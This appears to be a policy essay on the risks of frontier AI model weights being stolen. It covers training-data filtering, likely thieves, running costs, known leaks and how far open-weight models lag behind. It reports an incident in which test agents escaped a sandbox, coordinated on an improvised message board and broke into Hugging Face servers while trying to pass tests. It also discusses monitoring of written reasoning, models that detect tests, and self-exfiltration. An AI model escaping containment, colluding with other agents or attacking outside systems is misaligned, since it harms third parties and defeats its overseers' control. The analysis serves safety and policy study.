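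Research in 2026 on filtering training data has been mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. That is good news if the trend continues up to frontier models. The same paper mentions Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and related organisms from its training data. Other researchers restored some of its dual-use abilities by retraining it on those genomes.

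*DETER* (2026) is more discouraging. A model with about a billion weights, trained on data with medical text filtered out, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When the model was also trained against the subject, relearning took about 2.1 million tokens, still only 0.01% of its original training text. These numbers are far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical writing long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. Neither experiment used a model near the frontier or knowledge that was actually dangerous.

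According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier companies already do some basic filtering of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues complain that no company that mentions filtering says precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked, so outsiders cannot tell how much knowledge a stolen frontier model would lack.

Filtering training data is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, the danger with the most evidence behind it. A developer can leave out the small set of documents that teach a model about a particular virus, but hacking skill grows out of programming skill, and removing everything that contributes to it would make the product much less useful. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established which training material leads to which abilities. A developer may therefore be able to build a safeguard for biology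 that survives theft, at least against thieves without experts of their own, but this looks much harder for computer security.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company could train a closed model without the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database and connect the two only for trusted users. This would also help against theft, because someone who stole the weights would have to steal the database as well to get that knowledge.

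### Accidents without monitoring

Filtering training data does little to prevent accidents, in which a model causes damage nobody asked for. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text without toxic content were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not general tendencies, which it can pick up from almost any text.

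An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what such a tendency can lead to. The company was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task) in an environment meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been using an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

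Nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes their behaviour partly to persistence on tasks they could not solve. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. When OpenAI reviewed the training records of the model mainly responsible, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more frequent during one training run. Tendencies learned in training are stored in the weights, so anyone who copied that model would have copied them too.

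The safeguards that might have stopped the agents were outside the weights, and OpenAI had not applied them to this test. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also sold to customers, but in the test it ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines the reasoning a model writes down as it works, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

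Both findings make OpenAI look good. OpenAI calls the experiments behind the first finding preliminary, and it attributes the result to the software around ChatGPT in its blog post but to the software around Codex, its programming product, in the technical report. The second finding benefited from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation using what it had learned about these same agents. But the first result is so large that even a much smaller one would matter.

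Standing instructions are the easiest part of this protection to reproduce, because they are ordinary text. A thief who wanted the stolen model to stay out of other people's computers could write a page telling it to. Good monitoring is harder to reproduce, because it needs software that recognises the warning signs and people available to respond to an alert at night.

The incident also counts against the argument that developers are more careful than thieves, because here the developer was responsible for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's admission that it missed several signals. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In late June, a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack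 only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

Outsiders have only partly checked this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings in May and June and most of OpenAI's response.

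The better argument for keeping the weights with the developer is that it can respond after a model does harm. OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the model mainly responsible, restricted access to its weights and began training later models to stop when a task is impossible. If a stolen copy did the same, the victim might never learn who was running it. Even a thief who wanted to correct the fault would have to find it and retrain the model himself.

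Sometimes the safeguard is the decision not to release a model at all. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the set of things its user had permitted it to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far outside theirs. OpenAI's decision keeps the model from the public but does not change the weights. A thief who took them would have a model that OpenAI had judged unfit to release even with its filters and monitoring.

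Tse and colleagues are more doubtful about such risks. They leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes loss of control a greater risk than offering the model through a company's service does. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the opposing evidence is also thin. It comes largely from one company's tests on its own systems, and no one has reported a comparable accident with a stolen model. This evidence still suggests that the software and people around a model, which a thief of the weights doesn't get, can matter a great deal.

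### Thieves who take precautions

A company that steals a model to get a cheap assistant for its own staff has no reason to remove the model's refusals, and it loses little protection against misuse if its staff ask for nothing dangerous. It may still lose some of the refusals by accident if it retrains the model on its own documents. Tse and colleagues report that retraining a model on ordinary, harmless material can weaken its safety training.

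Refusals also do little to prevent damage that nobody requested. GPT-6 Astra still had its safety training when it carried out its unrequested attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulation. This thief would need his own filters and monitoring. He could build reasonable versions of both if he made the effort, and he would then be a careful deployer in most respects, but he would lack the developer's later fixes.

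The argument is harder to make when a state isolates the stolen model more strictly than its developer did. OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through a linked service that could reach it. A military laboratory could run the same model on machines with no outside connection. As long as it did, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much less likely than it was at OpenAI, so the theft would have increased protection against that kind of accident.

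Such a state would still know less about the model than its developer does. OpenAI could trace the agents' behaviour back through its training records, which are not part of the weights. A thief with only the weights would have to find the model's bad tendencies by testing it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. Strict isolation is also hard to maintain once the model is useful, because a state that stole it for intelligence work or hacking would eventually want to connect it to other systems. Isolation also doesn't limit what the state's own officials ask for. They could keep the model off the internet permanently and still use it to help design a weapon.

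## Who could steal a model and how they would use it

Few people have both the skill to get past a developer's security and a use for the model that would make the theft worth the effort.

### How well the companies guard their weights

Sources for a December 2026 *Financial Times* report put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. If they are right, states are the likelier thieves, because the companies can more or less hold off everyone else. Free Press Journal quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considers well below what it would take to stop China.

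In August, Anthropic admitted that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers, which fits that rating. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, the company aims to protect against cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, and says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard.

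The same commentary lists ten of Anthropic's controls, including approval by two people before anyone can reach the weights, central monitoring for unusual activity, and a cap on how fast data can leave the network. The cap works because the weights file is so big that copying it slowly gives the company time to notice. For illustration, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy 1,000 gigabytes at 10 megabytes a second, and more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how much to rely on them.

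In the replies that Protothema reports, neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that requires companies and governments to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic also said, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted how staff use the computers on which it develops models.

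OpenAI tightened its security rules in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a policy of keeping internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, and of letting employees work only on projects they are cleared for. A year later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that had no direct internet connection, so a policy of keeping systems offline does not guarantee that they are isolated.

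A rating can also go out of date while a company's defences stay the same. RAND described its attackers by their number, time and money as of 2024, and AI may have changed what a small group can do with a given budget. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, reports Anthropic's claim that it has. Anthropic is hardly neutral, since it also sells AI to defenders. Defenders can also use the same tools to find their own weaknesses. But if the claim is even partly true, a company at SL3 by the standards of 2024 may no longer be able to stop a crime syndicate.

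### What it costs to run a stolen model

AI companies don't publish the sizes of their leading closed models, so any estimate of the hardware needed to run a stolen one has to assume a size. If the model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, has 1,128 gigabytes of memory if each chip has 141. The whole model would fit on that one server, with about 128 gigabytes left for the text being processed.

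If each accelerator rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. Rental prices depend on the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract, but even at double the price, a year would cost only $420,000. A model five times as large would need at least five such servers, which would cost a little over $1 million a year at $3 per accelerator-hour. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would let the smaller model run on four accelerators, but would usually make its output somewhat worse.

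One server runs the model slowly, but fast enough for many purposes. To produce a token, it has to read every weight that the calculation uses. Accelerators of this type read about 4.8 terabytes a second, so eight of them can read the full 1,000 gigabytes about 38 times a second. That limits a single conversation to about 38 tokens, or nearly 30 words, a second. Many recent models run faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The server can also work on many conversations at once, since it can use each reading of the weights for all of them.

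Suppose a thief ran the model as a public service for ten million people, each using 10,000 tokens a day. If a server handling many requests together produces 1,000 tokens a second, the service would need nearly 1,160 servers, at about $240 million a year, and more for busy hours. The thief would also need support staff and a way to take payment without getting caught.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit by selling public access to a stolen model. He says he wrote the post, a list of possible motives, in about an hour, but his reasoning on this point is sound. A state such as Russia lacks OpenAI's chips and economies of scale, so it could not match OpenAI's prices. It might be able to compete if it stole a model that was not yet on sale and was the best available for the money, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release the model itself and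 undercut the thief.

Selling access openly would also expose the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious service.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the thief and the developer want the same customers. People whom OpenAI refuses to serve can't buy from it at its lower price, and some would pay extra for a model with no filters and no record of what they asked. They could also use open-weight models or buy black-market access to commercial ones. A thief with a few servers might do reasonable business with these customers, but he would have to find them without attracting the attention of the police.

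### States

RAND estimates that each of the top countries can mount more than a hundred SL4 operations a year, which makes states a formidable threat to companies at SL3. An intelligence service might be able to steal an AI company's weights with an ordinary operation instead of using one of its few top-priority ones.

How much a state would gain from stealing a model depends on what it already has. Nevo thought a state could gain years, which is most likely for a country that lags well behind. Banerjee sees the most value in models that their developers have not released, especially if they speed up AI research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. Outsiders can't buy access to such a model, so theft may be the only way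 to get it.

Stolen weights are less useful for learning how to build the next model. Banerjee points out that they reveal the architecture but not much else. However, if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief could question it about them. He adds that anyone who got far enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's research secrets too.

The findings on encryption give intelligence agencies a more specific motive to steal a model. Protothema describes the concern that some of them already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Newer encryption will protect future messages, but not messages encrypted with the old system that an agency has already copied. A model that could help break the old system would therefore stay valuable to the agency long after banks and governments had upgraded.

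How states use frontier models through ordinary accounts is evidence of what they want from them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes hackers who used AI at nearly every stage of a campaign against Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. They built a system that checked whether security software had caught their malware and, if so, rewrote the code until it evaded detection. Anthropic thought their methods were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government has linked to Russian foreign intelligence. Other users, in China, Russia and Yemen, worked on software for weapons or gathered information for weapons programmes.

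These attributions are Anthropic's own, but they suggest that state-linked users can get a good deal out of a commercial model without stealing it, which weakens the motive for theft. However, Anthropic could find and ban these users because they were using its computers. According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's risk report, stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make theft more attractive by comparison. A developer that closes the easier routes may therefore have to strengthen its weight security to stay as safe as before.

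A state would probably guard a stolen model closely. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish the weights, because doing so would reveal the theft, damage its diplomatic relations, and lead the developer to tighten security before the next attempt. For the same reasons, a state has reason to limit the number of copies and the number of people who know about them. It could also afford its own machines and isolate them, which would prevent some accidents.

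A state's care in using a stolen model would not make its purposes any safer. The group that attacked Ukrainian officials appears to have been methodical, which made it more dangerous. A state could also lose the model to other thieves, since it would still be worth stealing and the NSA has had its own hacking tools stolen.

### Criminal groups

Criminals who want to use AI have less reason to steal weights because it is easier to steal access to a model. In what security firms call LLMjacking, they take the digital keys a business uses to reach a commercial model, then use the model at the business's expense or resell the access.

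Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that disclosed incidents between October and early November 2026. Wiz followed stolen keys from two companies. In both cases someone tested the key within half an hour. One key was then barely used until the fourth day, when it was used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, about 90% of which succeeded. The other appeared after a week in what looked like a resale operation, where a single address made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Wiz put the cost of the two cases at over $100,000.

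*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a Google investigation that found larger losses. Some organisations incurred $1 million in fraudulent charges before anyone cut off the access. At the rental price assumed above, $1 million would rent nearly five of the eight-accelerator servers for a year. When a thief uses a stolen key, the victim pays for the hardware, the developer maintains it, and the thief can use any of the developer's models that the key allows. Someone who stole the weights would have to pay for the hardware himself, to run a model that soon falls behind.

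But a key is sometimes a poor substitute for the weights, because the developer can revoke it and the developer's filters still apply. A gang that wanted help with something the filters reliably block would get more from the weights, or from an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

Extortion, which Banerjee's list omits, may be a better business than selling access. A gang could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. It would need no servers or customers, and criminals already know how to ransom stolen data. A developer that paid could never verify that the gang had deleted its copy, but if it refused, the gang might publish the weights to make its next threat credible, regardless of the harm the model then did.

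Criminals would probably take little care with a stolen model. A reseller of stolen access has no interest in what customers ask the model to do. The groups in Google's investigation have begun to specialise, with some breaking in and others reselling the access. If weights were sold in a similar way, there would be several people between the thief and whoever ran the model. Criminals who ran it for their own hacking would want it to stay on target, but if it attacked someone else, they could hardly contact the victim as a developer could.

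The main doubt is whether criminal syndicates are able to steal a model, though a capable one might succeed against security slightly below SL3. CNA reports that affiliates of ShinyHunters, a large criminal collective linked to attacks on major companies, have used Claude in their operations. Nothing suggests that they have tried to steal it.

### Insiders and activists

An employee may not need to break in, because people who train and test models have to use the weights in some form. A company that made this too hard would slow its own research. Requiring two people's approval helps against one disloyal researcher but not against two who work together.

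A much larger group of people has some access to a company's models. According to the blogger's commentary, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in April 2026 and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. Over the preceding year, roughly 50,000 people had given feedback on Anthropic's models through such companies, and only those companies had vetted these people. A company can tolerate such broad access provided that it properly separates its weights from the service contractors use.

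Insiders may act for money, under pressure from a government or out of conviction. Banerjee considers activists who might release a stolen model because they believe AI models should be free for everyone. Someone who thinks a handful of companies has too much power could do the same, and might believe that releasing the model makes the world safer.

Once someone publishes stolen weights, his own caution hardly matters. He may never run the model himself, but he gives it to everyone who can afford a server, and the risk then depends on the least careful of them. The cost of running the model offers only modest protection. A terrorist group could rent a $24-an-hour machine for a month for about $17,000, though it might struggle to set the model up and would still need the materials and skills to carry out its plans.

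Banerjee also includes the model itself among the possible thieves, since a model with goals of its own might copy its weights to computers that its developer doesn't monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security in its chapter on misalignment, as one of the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for ways to pass a test, not trying to copy themselves elsewhere. Some controls, such as a cap on outgoing data, work the same way whether an employee or a model attempts the theft.

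### People who would buy a stolen copy

A buyer of stolen weights needs only money and hardware, so a market would make them available to people who could never steal them themselves. Banerjee imagines a country paying more than $100 million for frontier weights, but gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. Free models may be only a couple of months behind, the buyer could not make money by offering the model to the public, and the weights would teach it little about AI research. He assumes that only countries competing in AI would be interested.

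That assumption seems too narrow. A government with no AI industry might want a hacking or weapons-design assistant that no American company could switch off, and it would judge the price against its military budget rather than revenue from customers. CNA describes a researcher in a region Anthropic doesn't serve who disguised his location and used Claude for weeks to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. His institution might pay for a copy he could use without the risk of being banned.

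Selling the weights is harder than selling most stolen goods because every buyer can make copies for almost nothing and sell them. The thief therefore has to earn most of his money from the first sale or keep his buyers from reselling. The price would tend to fall as copies spread, bringing the model within reach of poorer and probably less careful buyers. A state that bought the model for its own use would have reasons to keep it secret that a broker would lack.

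Buyers would also start out knowing less about the model than the thief. They would have to trust that the file was complete and that nobody had tampered with it, and they would not have the developer's test results. A government laboratory could run its own tests, but a small company or an armed group would probably just start using the model and find its faults that way.

### The record of thefts and leaks

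Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, public case of weight theft up to December 2025. Presumably they did not count two older leaks cited by RAND, in which people with permission to hold a model's weights passed them on. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the files on an internet forum. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer.

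Both models had about 70 billion weights or fewer, a small fraction of the size in the running-cost example, and neither would now count as a frontier model. The leaks show that an insider can be motivated by mere enthusiasm. We can't conclude from them that most thieves publish what they take, because the public learned of these leaks only through publication.

Around the start of October 2026, Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, asked five AI companies for data. Reuters, reporting on his letters, wrote that there were few known cases. According to ynet, the *Financial Times* report two months later contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

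Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models and helps customers adapt them, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. The intruders accessed data that included a few customers' unfinished model weights, according to a bulletin summarised by 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. These were apparently not the weights of a frontier model. The intruders were a financially motivated group and seem to have wanted keys to resell, so the weights may have been incidental.

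The Fireworks case also suggests that a company's early reassurances may be unreliable. After the first break-in, according to Infobae, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had reached its models. A month later it reported that intruders had reached the unfinished weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, connects this access with the first break-in. If so, the company's initial check missed it, but other accounts leave open whether the intruders reached the weights only in the second break-in.

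The lack of confirmed thefts is stronger evidence against theft by activists than against theft by intelligence services. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that an activist has stolen and published a frontier model at 30%. The public would have at least a 90% chance of hearing about such a theft, so hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 4% or less. Suppose the initial estimate for theft by an intelligence service is also 30%, but the public would have only a 20% chance of hearing about it. Hearing nothing then lowers the estimate only to about 26%.

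The public record is therefore good evidence that nobody has recently published a stolen frontier model, but very weak evidence that no state has one. Khanna's request could improve this evidence a little by revealing cases that companies have kept quiet, but it can't reveal thefts they never noticed.

### Careless thieves and hostile ones

A thief who is "less careful than the developer" may neglect precautions against accidents, or may take every such precaution and still intend harm.

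The main danger from a major state that steals a model is that it would deliberately use the model against other people. It can test and isolate the model, and it has a motive to keep it secret. A state with good spies but no AI industry is more likely to be careless as well, because it would have fewer people who know how such models fail. Criminals are careless about side effects and usually harm people only as far as making money requires. An activist who releases the model publicly may mean no harm but still produce the most careless outcome, because he gives up all control over who uses it and for what.

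The most likely thieves are therefore not the most careless ones. If present security stops most criminals and lone insiders but not states, it already stops many of the people who would be most careless with a stolen model. The case for stronger protection then rests more on what a hostile government would deliberately do with the model, and on whether it could keep its copy secure.

The chance that a stolen model leaks again can matter more than how careful the thief is. Suppose a state has a 3% chance of causing a disaster with a stolen model, about the same as a careful developer, and a 20% chance of letting the copy escape to someone with a 30% chance of causing one. The escape adds a 6% risk. If the two risks are independent, the total is a little under 9%, and about two thirds of it comes from the second holder. These numbers are invented, but a thief's caution matters less if the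 thief can't guard the weights any better than the company they were stolen from.

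## The objection that others will soon have the same capability anyway

Even the most careless thief adds little to the danger if everyone else is about to get an equally capable model. Suppose he copies the world's best model in January, and in May a developer publishes one just as good for anyone to download. From then on, every careless person who can afford a server has the capability, including the many who could never have stolen it, so the theft changed only who had it first. A company that spends heavily on guarding its weights has gained a few months' delay, and it might have done more good by helping people prepare for models that were coming regardless.

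Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a general version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They think such policies are very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training is minor for a state or a rich company and keeps falling. They would rather make society harder to damage, whoever holds the models. Gomes, who writes about countries that cannot afford to train their own models, likewise doubts that restrictions in any one country can contain the spread of open-weight models.

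Neither work is mainly about theft. Banerjee comes closer to applying the argument to it, since he gives the small lead over free models as one reason why stolen weights would sell for little. The argument is weaker here, though. Gomes worries that restrictions push honest users towards providers with less oversight, and a ban on open models might well do that. Securing a company's own servers would not, because honest users don't rely on stolen weights. It also needs no agreement between countries. The claim about time still applies, because however good the security is, it can delay careless use of a capability only until someone else publishes it.

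Google DeepMind expressed a related doubt in the February 2025 version of its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that they would reduce the risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It added that its own adoption of the measures might depend on what others did.

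The objection is reasonable when several companies have equally capable models. Suppose five do, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft is 67%. Perfect security at one company lowers it only to 59%, while halving the chance at all five lowers it to 41%. If thieves can choose their target, securing one company helps even less, because they will go to the one with the weakest security. But when one company is well ahead, nobody else has an equal model to steal, so the leader's security matters a great deal. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how long a leader stays ahead and on who catches up.

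### How far behind the free models are

Open release spreads a capability more widely than any other route. Researchers measure how soon it happens by the lag between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Lags for other flagship releases since 2024 ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

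A lag measured this way is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and it was 93 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by averaging the lag over every day in a period. It found an average lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026, slightly more than the three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

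The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. To account for the margin of error in its index scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher best estimate, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). It may count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the generous definition, but not under the stricter one.

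The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

Trend lines on a single measure can give a very different impression. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended one such line, not very seriously, and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. It added that a single measure gives an incomplete picture, and repeated the analysis for 18 measures. When that date arrived, Raschka measured a lag of three months.

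Hacking ability matters more to the case for preventing theft than average ability across all tasks, because most of the evidence of danger concerns hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) contains the most detailed measurement. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

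AISI also tested models in simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and a model may stall for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. AISI had earlier measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in hacking had shrunk while Epoch's general lag grew slightly.

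Others have measured different skills or later models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model with closed ones in hacking and overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index for hacking alone, on which Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came first among open-weight models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by the firm Lyptus Research that measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning based on photos of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly.

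| Measured by | Skill | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
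| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |

"Soon" therefore means roughly three to seven months after a model goes on sale. These figures don't suggest that dangerous skills spread more slowly than harmless ones. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. However, AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, and none of these measurements covers biological weapons.

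### What an average lag can hide

A model can be only slightly behind on a general index and still be far behind in one skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out. The Decoder reports that the British and American institutes then tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32%, which was still higher than GLM-5.2's score.

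The size of the gap also depends on the index. On the one Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which puts Kimi at 92% of Claude's score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 47 and 65 for the same two models on another index from the same company, Artificial Analysis, which puts Kimi at 72%. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the tests in the second index, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on some of the new ones. Neither percentage measures how much harm a model could help with.

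Test scores can also differ from performance on real work. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise their scores on public ones. Its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index. They write that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Kimi K3's lag was only about a month shorter than R1's, so the practical difference between open and closed models may have shrunk much more than the measured lag.

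A lag in months is also a poor measure of what the weaker model cannot do. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task that leading models complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, it was about three hours of a human expert's time. Open-weight models are also about 5.7 months behind, so they can do tasks roughly half as long.

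An attacker may be able to make up that difference by spending more on running the model. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the same rate. If open-weight models gain as much from a bigger budget, an attacker who spends heavily on running one could do more than someone who runs the best closed model on a small budget. A thief could also spend more on running a stolen model.

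All these lags are measured from when the public gets access to a closed model, but a thief could steal the weights before then. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, someone who steals the weights the day the model is finished has them seven months before the public has an equivalent model.

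Finally, the measurements show the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, but not how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### How the followers keep up

Whether the lag stays this short depends partly on its causes, one of which is that training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. More actors can afford any given capability (the access effect). But each developer can also achieve more with its existing budget (the performance effect), and those with the largest budgets tend to reach new capabilities first.

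Suppose a leader uses ten times as much computation as a follower, and the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report for 2012 to 2023. The follower reaches the leader's present level after about 27 months. By then, the leader can get ten times as much from the same machines. The falling need for computation therefore spreads old capabilities to almost everyone eventually, while new ones appear first at a few companies. Weight security can affect who else has the new capabilities, though it cannot stop the old ones from spreading this way.

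Prices for running models have fallen faster. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He adds that the largest savings have come in running finished models, while training remains the main obstacle for most countries. Lower running costs make a free or stolen frontier model more affordable for careless operators, but they don't give anyone a new one.

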